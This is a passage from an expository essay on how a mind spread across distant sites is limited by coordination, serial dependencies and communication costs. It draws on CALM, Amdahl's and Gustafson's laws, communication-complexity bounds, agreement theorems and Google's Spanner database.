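That reasoning could also help it cope with delay. Mahajan and colleagues assume that the storage system doesn't use the meaning of the values it stores, but a mind could infer from a fuel report that an engine is probably overheating. Such a guess may be useful, but it isn't guaranteed to be right.

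### Retractions, budgets and irreversible acts

Suppose London discovers that a passing cloud caused dip 1. It can add dip 1 to a list of retractions, like the list of deletions for the asteroid catalogue, and this list merges as easily as the observations do. But the number of valid dips can now fall from three to two. If Tokyo has already reported a planet, it has to withdraw the report. To be sure this won't happen, Tokyo would have to check with every other site that it hasn't retracted any of the three dips.

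Tokyo can avoid this by making a narrower claim. "Dips 1, 2 and 3 would together suggest a planet" stays true even if dip 1 turns out to be a cloud. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a similar method for online shopping, in which a customer's checkout message lists every earlier change to the cart. Each server waits until it has processed everything on the list, so the servers don't need to coordinate.

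The list of retractions also keeps growing. The sites can erase old entries to save space, but first they have to agree that none of them still needs those entries. They can reach this agreement in the background.

Making sure a budget is spent only once is harder. Suppose the mind has enough money for one new probe, and a site may buy it only if no other site has. While the link is down, Tokyo and London could both buy one, much as the halves on Earth and Mars could overspend their shared account. No method of merging can prevent this, because each purchase depended on the other site not having made one.

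*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem beyond the database queries of the original proof. It calls an irrevocable decision a "commitment" if it excludes a possibility that nothing else can replace. Suppose three sites are voting on whether to launch a probe. After two yes votes, any site can announce that the launch has won, because the third vote can't change the result. After one yes and one no, a site can report that there is no majority yet. But to declare a final tie, it has to make a commitment by closing the polls and excluding the third vote.

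A commitment doesn't always require discussion. If only Tokyo may spend the probe budget, it can do so even while its link to London is down. The sites do have to agree when a decision involves resources with different owners. If Tokyo controls a rocket and London controls its launch pad, each could otherwise promise what it controls to a different mission.

Sometimes it's easier to risk a conflict and repair the damage than to prevent it. An online shop that accidentally sells its last item twice can apologize and send one customer a coupon. A mind could handle a double-booked telescope the same way, but it couldn't take back a rocket launch.

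A mind can therefore pool its evidence without coordination. It needs coordination only for retractions that could overturn a final conclusion, resources that only one part can use, and acts that it can't reverse. One way is to record these decisions in a shared log and use a consensus protocol to fix their order. Hellerstein explains that the sites can then carry them out without further coordination, because a longer log only adds to the earlier results. The protocol doesn't have to order decisions whose order makes no difference, such as two deposits into the same account.

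*UniStore* (2021) describes a database that uses causal consistency by default and strong consistency for operations that need it. Adding a Paxos-based protocol to a causally consistent database isn't enough to make the combination survive failures. In a mind, Tokyo might commit to a launch because of an observation from London, and London might then crash before any site besides Tokyo had received that observation. The mind would have to copy the observation to enough other sites before making the launch decision final.

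## How much faster more processors can make a mind think

Even if a mind's parts could exchange messages instantly and never disagreed, some steps in a task would have to wait for the results of others, and extra processors can't shorten that wait.

In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), Amdahl argued from this that adding processors had limited value. His paper gave no equation, according to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), but others later turned his argument into the formula known as Amdahl's law.

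Suppose a task takes one processor an hour. A share p of that hour goes on work that any number of processors could divide evenly. The rest, 1 − p, is the serial fraction, which has to run step by step. With N processors, the serial part still takes 1 − p hours, but the parallel part takes only p/N. The speedup, S, is the old time divided by the new one:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If a task takes one processor an hour and 95% of it can be done in parallel, the other 5% still takes three minutes. No number of processors can finish the task in less than that, so the speedup can't exceed 20 times.

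| Parallel share | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

Real systems often fall short of these figures because they also spend time communicating, as Mieczkowski and colleagues found when they timed teams of language-model agents.

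### A larger problem in the same time

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to contradict the law. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs with serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8% on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200 for those fractions, but the group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

Gustafson argued that people rarely use a bigger computer to run the same problem. They run a bigger problem, such as a more detailed simulation, in about the same time. Suppose a run takes an hour on N processors, with a share p of that hour spent on parallel work. A single processor would need the same 1 − p hours for the serial part, but pN hours for the parallel part, because it would have to do the work of all N. The speedup is therefore:

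S = (1 − p) + pN

With p at 95% and 1,000 processors, this comes to about 950.

The two laws are consistent, because p means something different in each. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) gives an example in which ten processors spend six seconds on serial work and four on parallel work. One processor would need 6 + (4 × 10) = 46 seconds instead of 10, so the speedup is 4.6. The serial work takes up 60% of the time on ten processors but 13% on one. Gustafson's formula uses the first percentage and Amdahl's uses the second, and both give 4.6.

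Which formula is more useful depends on whether the mind wants to finish the same task sooner or do more in the same time. If it has to find out whether a rock will hit its probe, Amdahl's law limits how much sooner extra processors can give it the answer. If it has a year to search for planets, 1,000 times as many processors may let it search nearly 1,000 times as many stars.

Gustafson's formula assumes that the serial part doesn't grow with the problem. That is reasonable for a weather forecast that covers a larger area, but not for one that goes further into the future, since each hour's weather depends on the hour before. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) also warns against confusing more work with a larger problem. If the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, 1,000 times the work allows a problem only ten times as large. If each extra move a mind plans doubles the number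 of possibilities, 1,000 times the work lets it look about ten moves further ahead.

### When extra parts make a mind slower

Neither formula allows for the possibility that adding processors slows the whole system down. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses a formula that does, the universal scalability law:

S = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

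The coefficient a measures contention, the time parts spend queuing for something that only one of them can use at a time. In a mind, that shared resource could be a telescope or the leader in Paxos. The coefficient b measures the time spent keeping the parts' copies of shared data consistent. It multiplies N(N − 1) because each of the N parts may have to exchange data with all the others. If b is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with a as the serial fraction.

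With a = 0.03 and b = 0.0001, ten processors give a speedup of 7.8. The speedup peaks at about 20 with 98 processors, then falls to 7.6 with 1,000, so this mind would think slightly more slowly with 1,000 processors than with ten. In general, the speedup peaks when the number of processors equals the square root of (1 − a)/b.

These values of a and b are only illustrative. Engineers usually find them by fitting the curve to measurements of a particular system, and they depend on its design. Gunther lists read-only database queries as a task for which both are zero, while updates to shared records make both positive. A mind can therefore lower b by letting its parts pool evidence without coordination. Sending all messages through a leader, as HotStuff does, also reduces the number of exchanges, but the parts may then have to queue for the leader, which raises a.

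The formula also treats b as constant. In a spread-out mind, new parts may be farther away than the old ones, so each exchange takes longer and the peak comes earlier. But if each part exchanges data only with a few neighbours, the time spent on exchanges doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs, and there may be no peak.

### The longest chain of dependent steps

Amdahl's law divides a task into a fully serial part and a fully parallel part, but most tasks have more complicated dependencies between their steps. Computer scientists describe such a task with two numbers. Its work, W, is the total number of steps. Its span, D, is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each step takes one unit of time, N processors need at least W/N or D units, whichever is larger.

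A schedule that never leaves a processor idle while a step is ready to run gets close to this minimum. All the processors can be busy at once for at most W/N units of time. Whenever a processor is idle, every ready step is already running, which shortens the longest remaining chain, so this can be true for at most D units in total. The task therefore takes at most W/N + D, which is at most twice the best possible time.

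Suppose a task's work is a million steps and its span is 1,000. With 100 processors, it takes between 10,000 and 11,000 units of time. With a million processors, it still takes at least 1,000, so the speedup can't exceed 1,000. *Cilk*, by Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues, found that work and span accurately predicted how fast programs ran on the parallel computing system it describes.

Work and span don't include the time messages take to travel, which adds up quickly when each step has to wait for a distant part. A spread-out mind should therefore keep its long chains of reasoning within one small region and use its distant parts for work that doesn't need quick replies.

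### Is the problem serial, or only the method?

The serial fraction depends on the method, so a different method for the same problem may have a smaller one. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) shows this with sorting. One way to sort 1,000 items is to divide them among many processors, let each sort its share, and then merge the sorted lists in pairs. A single processor does the final merge, which takes about 1,000 steps however many processors are available.

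Another way is to give every pair of items its own processor and compare all the pairs at once. Each item's place in the list depends on how many others it beat. Processors can count these wins in about ten steps by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. This removes the bottleneck, but it takes about a million processors and far more total work.

A mind therefore has no fixed serial fraction, and a more intelligent mind might find methods with a shorter span. Shi notes that Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas both assume that a program takes the same total number of steps on one processor as on many, so neither formula predicts the effect of a new method. The same limitation applies to Amdahl-style arguments about an intelligence explosion if the AI can change how it does its research.

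Nobody knows whether every problem that one processor can solve in polynomial time also has a fast parallel method. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Greenlaw and colleagues call a problem highly parallel if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of its size. Sorting is highly parallel, but some polynomial-time problems have no known method that fast.

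The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out what the last gate in a circuit of logic gates outputs, given the circuit's diagram and its inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order, because each may depend on the outputs of earlier ones. The problem is P-complete, which means that any problem with a polynomial-time solution can be quickly translated into it. A fast parallel method for it would therefore give a fast parallel method for all of those problems. Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

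Even if they are right, a mind could still solve a P-complete problem considerably faster by using more processors. A method that cut a million steps to 1,000 would be very useful, even if its running time grew too quickly with input size for the problem to count as highly parallel. P-completeness also concerns a problem's hardest cases, and the cases a mind actually meets may be easier.

### One long chain of thought or many short ones

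*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) proposes that many important problems in reasoning, planning and simulation are inherently serial, so more parallel computation alone won't solve them. The argument assumes that some problems with polynomial-time solutions have no fast parallel method.

The hypothesis matters for language models because most of them are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). This limits how many steps, each building on the one before, a model can take to produce each token. Writing out its reasoning in a chain of thought lets the model take more steps, because each new token becomes an input to the next pass.

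Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper limit on how much serial computation can happen between these readable steps. They broke each model down into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and counted the operations in the longest chain that must run in sequence. The limit is 4,490 operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model they analysed, which has 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. A model with 27 times as many parameters therefore has a limit only 2.6 times as high.

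A long sequence of passes doesn't necessarily add much serial computation. Diffusion models produce an output by refining it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that, if the intermediate drafts aren't readable, the upper limit on one such language model's serial computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes, up to 48. But Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, even infinitely many passes don't let a diffusion model solve inherently serial problems, because the output settles quickly and later passes change little.

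Several experiments have compared one long chain of thought with a vote among many short ones. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, gave models a list of connections between points and asked which of two points was connected to a starting point. The route ran through a series of junctions. At each one, the model had to choose between two paths to the next, one twice as long as the other, and could not tell which was shorter.

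In a simplified mathematical version of this task, a chain that is too short almost never reaches the end, so it can do little better than guess. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that the number of chains a majority vote then needs grows exponentially with the number of junctions. In tests on real models, including one with 32 billion parameters, they also found that small cuts in chain length could require many more chains to compensate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks with many successive steps, where voting helped slightly, but much less than a chain of thought with the same number of tokens.

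*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite on mathematics problems. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than a single chain that researchers kept extending by telling the model to "wait" and think more. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and extra thinking sometimes made their answers worse. The results are compatible because voting can help when each chain is long enough to reach an answer but sometimes makes mistakes, and it helps little when every chain is too short to finish.

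### Guessing ahead

A mind can also start on the next step before it has the result of the last one. Computer chips do this routinely. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) explains that chips use past patterns to predict which way a program will branch, so that they don't have to wait.

Suppose London has to ask Tokyo 100 questions, and each depends on the answer to the one before. At 200 milliseconds per round trip, this takes 20 seconds. London could instead guess each answer and send the next question immediately. When a guess turns out wrong, London discards everything that depended on it and continues from the correct answer. If 90% of its guesses are right, it settles about ten questions per round trip, so the exchange takes about two seconds.

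This works only if Tokyo's answers are predictable. If they aren't, London can prepare for every possible answer, but even with yes-or-no questions, looking ten answers ahead means preparing for 1,024 possibilities, and looking 50 ahead means more than a quadrillion. London also can't safely do anything irreversible based on a guess.

In principle, a mind could guess a whole chain of results and have separate processors check all the steps at once. But Liu and colleagues point out that the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain. For a chain of 100 steps with ten possible results each, a mind guessing at random would need about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

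Searching many branches at once works better when any of several approaches might succeed. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 simultaneous attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. The mind still has to wait for a successful attempt to finish. If every proof takes at least 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before, no number of attempts can produce a proof in less time than it takes to do 1,000 steps in sequence.

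A mind can save time on familiar questions by storing the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a large enough table of answers could replace any computation, however long, but the table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no input. With 300 such inputs, it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, so a mind can store answers only for a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet.

Finally, the mind can accept an approximate answer. It may not need to simulate every collision in an asteroid belt to choose a safe route through it. But approximation doesn't always remove the serial work. Liu and colleagues constructed decision problems in which even choosing an approximately optimal action is inherently serial, if the usual conjecture is true.

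## How many bits the parts must exchange

Extra processors also need data to work on. If a conclusion depends on one fact in Tokyo and another in London, at least one of those facts has to travel.

In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced a way to measure how much data has to travel. Suppose sites in Tokyo and London each hold a string of n bits and must compute something that depends on both strings. They exchange messages under a protocol chosen in advance. *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (2014) measures a protocol by the largest number of bits the two sites exchange for any pair of strings. The communication complexity of a problem is the smallest such number among all protocols that solve it. Only messages count, so each site can do any amount of computing without affecting the measure.

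London can always send all n of its bits to Tokyo, which then computes the answer alone. The sites can solve some problems with far fewer bits, but provably not others.

### Checking whether two memories match

Suppose the mind keeps one copy of its trillion-bit memory in Tokyo and another in London. Checking whether the copies are still identical is called the equality problem.

If sites in Tokyo and London each hold a trillion-bit memory and must determine with certainty whether the two copies match, they have to exchange at least a trillion bits. With fewer, there would be fewer possible conversations than possible memories, so for some pair of different memories, X and Y, the sites would exchange the same messages whether both held X or both held Y. If Tokyo then held X and London held Y, each site would receive the messages it would receive if the copies matched, and the sites would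 wrongly report a match.

The parts can exchange far fewer bits if they use random choices. Tokyo treats its memory as one huge number and divides it by a random prime number below 10²⁴. It sends London the prime and the remainder, about 160 bits in all. London divides its own memory by the same prime and compares the remainders.

Identical memories always pass this test, and different ones pass only if the prime divides their difference. That difference has at most a trillion prime factors, and there are about 18 billion trillion primes to choose from, so the chance of a mistake is less than one in ten billion. In general, checking whether two n-bit memories are equal takes on the order of n bits of communication without randomness and log n with it, as *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) summarises.

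If the memories differ, the sites can find the first difference by comparing the first halves, then splitting whichever half contains it and repeating. This takes about 40 comparisons and a few thousand bits. Each comparison depends on the result of the one before, so the search needs about 40 round trips. Those trips would take eight seconds between Tokyo and London, and 29 hours between Earth and Mars at their farthest.

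### Checking for contradictions

Two parts of a mind can have different memories without contradicting each other. Suppose one part is in Tokyo, the other is in London, and they share a numbered list of a trillion claims. The Tokyo part has marked the claims it accepts, and the London part has marked the claims it rejects. They want to know whether any claim has both marks.

Computer scientists call this set disjointness, and *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes it as a central problem in the field. Even if the sites use randomness and only need to be right two thirds of the time, they must exchange on the order of n bits in the worst case. This remains true when there is guaranteed to be at most one contradiction.

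The remainder test works for equality because a change anywhere in the memory almost always changes the remainder. No short summary detects contradictions this reliably. A single contradiction among a trillion claims leaves no trace elsewhere in the list, so checking a few thousand random claims will almost certainly miss it. But if Tokyo already suspects a particular claim, it can easily confirm the contradiction by sending the claim's number in 40 bits for London to look up.

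Solving some other problems would also solve disjointness, so they need at least as much communication. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, teaches this kind of argument as a standard way to prove a lower limit on the resources an algorithm needs. For example, a site in Tokyo might store how 1,000 research teams rank 1,000 telescopes, while a site in London stores how the telescopes' owners rank the teams. The sites must find a stable matching, in which no team and owner would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. *On The Communication Complexity of Finding an (Approximate) Stable Marriage* (2014) shows how to build a disjointness problem into the rankings, so that any stable matching reveals its answer. The sites therefore need to exchange on the order of a million bits to find one.

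### Fewer exchanges can mean far more bits

When messages are slow, a mind may want to send as few as possible, even if each has to be longer. The pointer chasing problem shows how much longer they can get.

Suppose Earth and Mars each have a table with a million entries. Each entry contains the number of an entry in the other planet's table, like a memory that calls up another memory stored elsewhere. The mind has to follow this chain for ten steps, starting from the first entry on Earth. If Earth starts and the planets take turns, each message only has to contain one entry number, which takes 20 bits, so ten messages take 200 bits.

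If the planets may send only nine messages and must always get the right answer, they must exchange at least 125,000 bits in the worst case. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) proves a minimum of n/8 bits for tables with n entries when the planets have one message too few. The same minimum applies if they may send ten messages but Mars has to go first, because Mars must then send a message before it has received the information that identifies which of its entries matters.

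Randomness reduces the number of extra bits needed to manage with one fewer message. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) describes a protocol by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson in which the two sides start by sharing a random part of their tables. The chain then has a good chance of passing through an entry the other side already has, which saves a message. For tables this size, the protocol uses a few million bits. The original ten-message method is hard to improve on in total bits. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) proves that even with any number of messages, a randomized protocol for k steps needs on the order of k log(n/k) bits on average.

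But delay may matter more than the number of bits. At 22 minutes per message, ten messages take 3 hours and 40 minutes. Mars could instead send its whole table of 20 million bits and let Earth follow the chain alone. Over a link that carries a million bits per second, this takes 22 minutes and 20 seconds. The mind sends 100,000 times as many bits but gets the answer about ten times sooner.

### How two reasoners can reach similar opinions

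The parts of a mind often need only similar opinions, which can take far less communication than an exact joint answer.

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann studied two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probability for every possible state of the world, and then learn different things. Both use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in light of evidence. Aumann proved that if their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. His theorem didn't establish how long they would have to talk to reach agreement.

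*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) limits how many messages two reasoners need to exchange to reach approximate agreement. They take turns announcing their current estimates and updating on what they hear. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates are within ε of each other, except with probability δ. This limit does not depend on how much each of them knows.

Suppose the parts in Tokyo and London are each estimating the probability that a star has a planet. Their estimates must be within 10 percentage points of each other with 95% probability, so ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. They need at most 2,000 messages.

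An exact probability could take infinitely many digits to write down, so Aaronson also analysed shorter messages. In one version, the sites round their estimates and add a little random noise. In the planet example, this takes at most 4,000 messages of 12 bits each, or 48,000 bits, even if each site has a trillion bits of evidence. Two-bit messages also work. They indicate only whether the sender's estimate is higher than, lower than or close to that of an imaginary observer who has heard the whole conversation but has no private evidence. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), but the proof allows for up to 6 million in the planet example, a figure Aaronson didn't try to make small.

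The proof tracks the square of an estimate, averaged over the possibilities in the prior. When Tokyo announces its estimate, London combines it with its own evidence. The average square of London's new estimate exceeds that of Tokyo's by the average squared gap between the two. As long as the sites' estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds at least δε². An estimate can't exceed 1, so neither can its average square, and this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

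These conversations would be very unlike human arguments. If London's estimate is 5% and Tokyo announces 90%, Tokyo should expect London's next estimate to be 90% on average. London might move to 85% or 95%, depending on what else it knows.

Exchanging 4,000 messages at 100 milliseconds each takes under seven minutes, but between Earth and Mars it could take two months. A better protocol may need far fewer messages. Aaronson constructed cases where announcing estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages but another protocol needs only two short ones. The best lower bound he could prove for all protocols is on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

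### What the agreement theorem leaves out

The theorem requires only that the sites agree, which is much easier than pooling what they know. Suppose Tokyo and London each hold one random bit, and the question is whether the bits match. Each site puts the probability of a match at 50%, so they agree from the start and can announce "50%" forever without learning anything. If Tokyo sent its bit, London would know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open the question of when an estimate that two reasoners agree on is also approximately correct.

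The guarantee also depends on the common prior. Aaronson thought this assumption was misguided for people, who don't start life with the same probabilities for everything. It's more plausible for a mind whose designer installs the same prior in every part before they separate. But the parts would have to keep that prior and change their opinions only in response to evidence. If the part in Tokyo changed how it reasons and the part in London didn't, the theorem would no longer apply.

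Computing the estimates is also hard. To update on Tokyo's announcement, London has to consider everything Tokyo might know, including what Tokyo might think London knows. Aaronson found a method that lets reasoners with limited computing power imitate the ideal conversation almost perfectly. But its number of computing steps is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), an expression that equals 8 billion in the planet example, so he called the method impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces perfect Bayesian reasoning with a form of calibration, which is much easier to compute. A reasoner is calibrated if, for example, the events it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

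Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped the assumption of a common prior to study how long people and AI systems would take to agree on objectives. The participants exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, then continue as in Aaronson's protocol. For two participants and one question, this takes on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world. Forty yes-or-no facts allow about a trillion states, and each further fact doubles that number. Unlike in Aaronson's protocol, extra knowledge therefore increases the number of messages needed.

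The final version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that the number of bits must grow with D only for protocols in which each bit can shift beliefs by a limited factor and the participants build their common prior in a particular way. A cleverer protocol might avoid this growth. For all protocols, the paper gives a minimum on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, where N participants have to agree on M questions. Doubling the number of questions doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it.

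### Learning from scattered data

A mind that observes the world from many sites can often combine what they learn without sending the observations themselves. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues studied this in *Distributed Learning, Communication Complexity and Privacy* (2012). Suppose ten sites are trying to learn which of 1,000 features a rock must have to contain a certain mineral. Each site sends a list of the features shared by all its rocks that contain the mineral, using one bit per feature. The rule consists of the features on all ten lists. This takes 10,000 bits, however many rocks the sites have examined. Balcan and colleagues also gave a general method, for many kinds of rule, in which communication grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required.

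Estimating many quantities at once takes more communication. In *Information-theoretic lower bounds for distributed statistical estimation with communication constraints*, Yuchen Zhang and colleagues (2013) asked how many bits the sites need to send to match the accuracy of one machine with all the data. In a standard problem, estimating averages from noisy measurements, each site has to send roughly one bit per average if the sites all report independently. With 100 sites and a billion averages, the total is around 100 billion bits, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

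Further discussion between the sites doesn't remove requirements of this kind. Mark Braverman and colleagues (2016), in *Communication lower bounds for statistical estimation problems via a distributed data processing inequality*, studied sites that can exchange any number of messages to predict an outcome from d factors, only a few of which matter. To reach the best possible accuracy, the total communication must be at least on the order of the number of sites multiplied by d, or by the number of observations per site if that is smaller. The sites can't reduce the total much by discussing only the factors that matter, because they first have to find out which ones do.

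The number of bits the parts must exchange depends partly on the size of the answer. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) considers a learner that must find the best values of many settings using only short messages about the data. In the hard case, the best value of each setting is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below zero. To get 90% of these signs right, the learner must receive at least 0.53 bits per setting, or 530 million bits for a billion settings. Splitting the bits into more messages doesn't reduce the total.

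Reports of single observations, however, can be very short. *Sequential 1-bit Mean Estimation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) studies how to estimate an average when each observation may contribute only one bit, such as whether a measurement is above a threshold. As the title indicates, the estimate can be made with close to the fewest possible observations.

Learning also takes a minimum number of rounds, as Yossi Arjevani and Ohad Shamir proved for a broad family of methods in *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization* (2015). They considered problems where learning means finding the lowest point of a single valley. If the valley curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, the sites have to correct their course many times. When the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest grows 100-fold, the minimum number of rounds grows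 about tenfold. Sites with similar data may need far fewer rounds, because each can get most of the way down using its own data.

### Moving numbers between processors

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung found in 1981 that a machine with a small fast memory must keep moving numbers in and out of that memory to multiply matrices. Dror Irony, Sivan Toledo and Alexander Tiskin extended the result to many processors in 2004.

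The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. If a processor has M numbers from each matrix and is working on M entries of the result, it can do at most M√M of these multiplications before it needs different numbers. If P processors share the work, at least one must therefore send or receive on the order of n³/(P√M) numbers, unless its memory can hold nearly everything it needs from the start.

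A processor with room for a million numbers can thus do about 1,000 multiplications for each number it receives. With room for a trillion, it can do about a million. A mind can reduce traffic between distant sites by giving each site a large memory and a large block of the work. The minimum traffic applies only to the ordinary method. Faster methods, such as the one Volker Strassen published in 1969, do fewer multiplications and can move fewer numbers.

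### When the parts can send less

The worst-case minimum may be far more bits than a mind usually needs. If Tokyo accepts only 1,000 of the trillion claims, it can send their numbers in 40,000 bits, and London can check them for contradictions. If the sites had identical memories yesterday and have recorded every change since, they need to compare only the changes. The worst-case minimum is high because it allows for inputs with no pattern the sites could use to shorten their messages.

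Approximate answers can also require far fewer bits. Suppose Tokyo and London each have a yes-or-no opinion on every claim and want to know how often they differ. If they choose 1,000 random claims in advance, Tokyo can send its opinions on them in 1,000 bits, and London can then usually estimate the share on which they differ to within about 3 percentage points. But for a much more precise estimate, such as counting the differences among a trillion claims to within about a million, they would have to exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

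How long the exchange takes depends on the capacity of the links as well as the number of bits. A trillion bits take about 17 minutes to send over one link that carries a billion bits per second, but ten seconds over a hundred such links working in parallel. In both cases, the signal also needs time to cross the distance.

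## How worldwide databases work around the impossibility results

Companies run databases that keep one consistent set of records at sites hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. The impossibility results apply to these databases just as they would to a spread-out mind. Engineers work around them by making the bad cases rare and arranging the data so that few operations have to wait for a distant site.

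The best-known example is Google's Spanner, which Corbett, Dean and colleagues described in *Spanner* (2012). It guarantees linearizability across the whole database, even when a change involves records on different continents.

### One write, step by step

Spanner divides its data into shards and usually keeps copies of each shard at three to five sites. The sites that hold a shard use Paxos to agree on changes to it, and one of them is the leader. Different shards can have leaders in different cities, so no single site has to handle every change.

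Suppose a mind keeps its telescope schedule in one shard, with copies in Tokyo, London and São Paulo, and the Tokyo copy is the leader. Someone changes the target to Saturn.

1. The request goes to Tokyo, which locks the schedule so that nobody else can change it at the same time.
2. Tokyo gives the change a timestamp.
3. Tokyo sends the change to the other two sites. Once either has stored it, a majority has it.
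4. Tokyo waits until the timestamp is certainly in the past.
5. Tokyo confirms the change and releases the lock.

Step 4 is necessary because clocks are never exactly right. Spanner's clock service, TrueTime, returns a range that is sure to contain the true time. Suppose Tokyo's clock reads noon and may be wrong by up to 4 milliseconds. Tokyo stamps the change with the latest time it could be, 4 milliseconds past noon. When its clock reads 8 milliseconds past noon, the true time must be at least 4 milliseconds past, and Tokyo can confirm the change. The wait is about twice the maximum clock error, but it runs alongside the exchange of messages in step 3. If those messages take 200 milliseconds, the wait adds no delay.

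Suppose the person who made the change phones a friend, who then changes a different shard whose leader is in London. London's timestamp can't be earlier than the true time, which has already passed Tokyo's timestamp. The second change therefore gets the later timestamp, even though the two leaders never exchanged a message. This solves Lamport's telephone problem with less accurate clocks than he required, because the Tokyo leader doesn't confirm the change until the true time must have passed its timestamp, even allowing for clock error.

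### What the clocks have to guarantee

Google equipped its data centres with both GPS receivers and atomic clocks because they fail for different reasons. Radio interference can disable a GPS receiver, while an atomic clock can slowly drift. Every 30 seconds, each machine checks several of these clocks and ignores any that are clearly wrong. Between checks, Spanner allows for the machine's own clock drifting by up to 200 microseconds per second, which adds up to 6 milliseconds. Communication delays add another millisecond. In 2012, the possible error therefore rose from about 1 to 7 milliseconds and dropped back after each check.

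Corbett and colleagues saw no insurmountable obstacle to reducing clock uncertainty below 1 millisecond. In 2023, Amazon announced that its time service could keep the clocks on some of its machines within microseconds of standard time.

Spanner's guarantee, unlike that of Paxos, depends on these limits. If a clock drifted faster than Spanner allows, the database could put two changes in the wrong order. Google considered this risk acceptable because processors in its machines failed six times as often as clocks. A company with worse clocks has to assume a larger error and wait longer, or risk putting changes in the wrong order. *NewSQL database systems are failing to guarantee consistency, and I blame Spanner* (2018) criticises databases modelled on Spanner for not providing the consistency they promise.

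### How long operations take

The table shows average times from 2012. The first three rows come from tests. The others come from a day of use by F1, Google's advertising database, which had three copies on the east coast of the United States and two on the west coast.

| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Change to one shard, with five copies less than 1 ms apart | 14.4 ms |
| Change across 50 shards | 42.7 ms |
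| Change across 200 shards | 150.5 ms |
| F1: read | 8.7 ms |
| F1: change to one shard | 72.3 ms |
| F1: change across several shards | 103.0 ms |

In the first test, Paxos took about 9 milliseconds and the wait for the clocks took about 5. The time was the same with one copy as with five because the leader contacts all the other copies at once. A change across several shards takes longer because every shard's leader must first promise to carry it out.

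Many reads are fast because they don't involve the leader. Spanner keeps timestamped old versions of every record, so a client in London can request, for example, the state of every shard as of ten seconds ago. Any copy of a shard can serve the read once it has every change up to that moment. All the parts of a mind with a memory like this could examine the same complete picture of its recent past, though the mind couldn't know its present state everywhere.

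Spanner also uses timestamps to schedule changes to the structure of a whole database. An ordinary transaction would be infeasible because it could involve millions of shards. Instead, Spanner picks a future time and registers it with every shard, and each shard switches when its clocks reach that time. This is a practical use of Halpern and Moses's timestamped common knowledge.

### Why Spanner is rarely unavailable

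During a partition, Spanner gives up availability to stay consistent, so sites that can't reach a majority stop accepting changes. But in 2017 Brewer, by then at Google, reported that Spanner was available more than 99.999% of the time inside the company, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Many teams at Google didn't write code to handle a Spanner outage.

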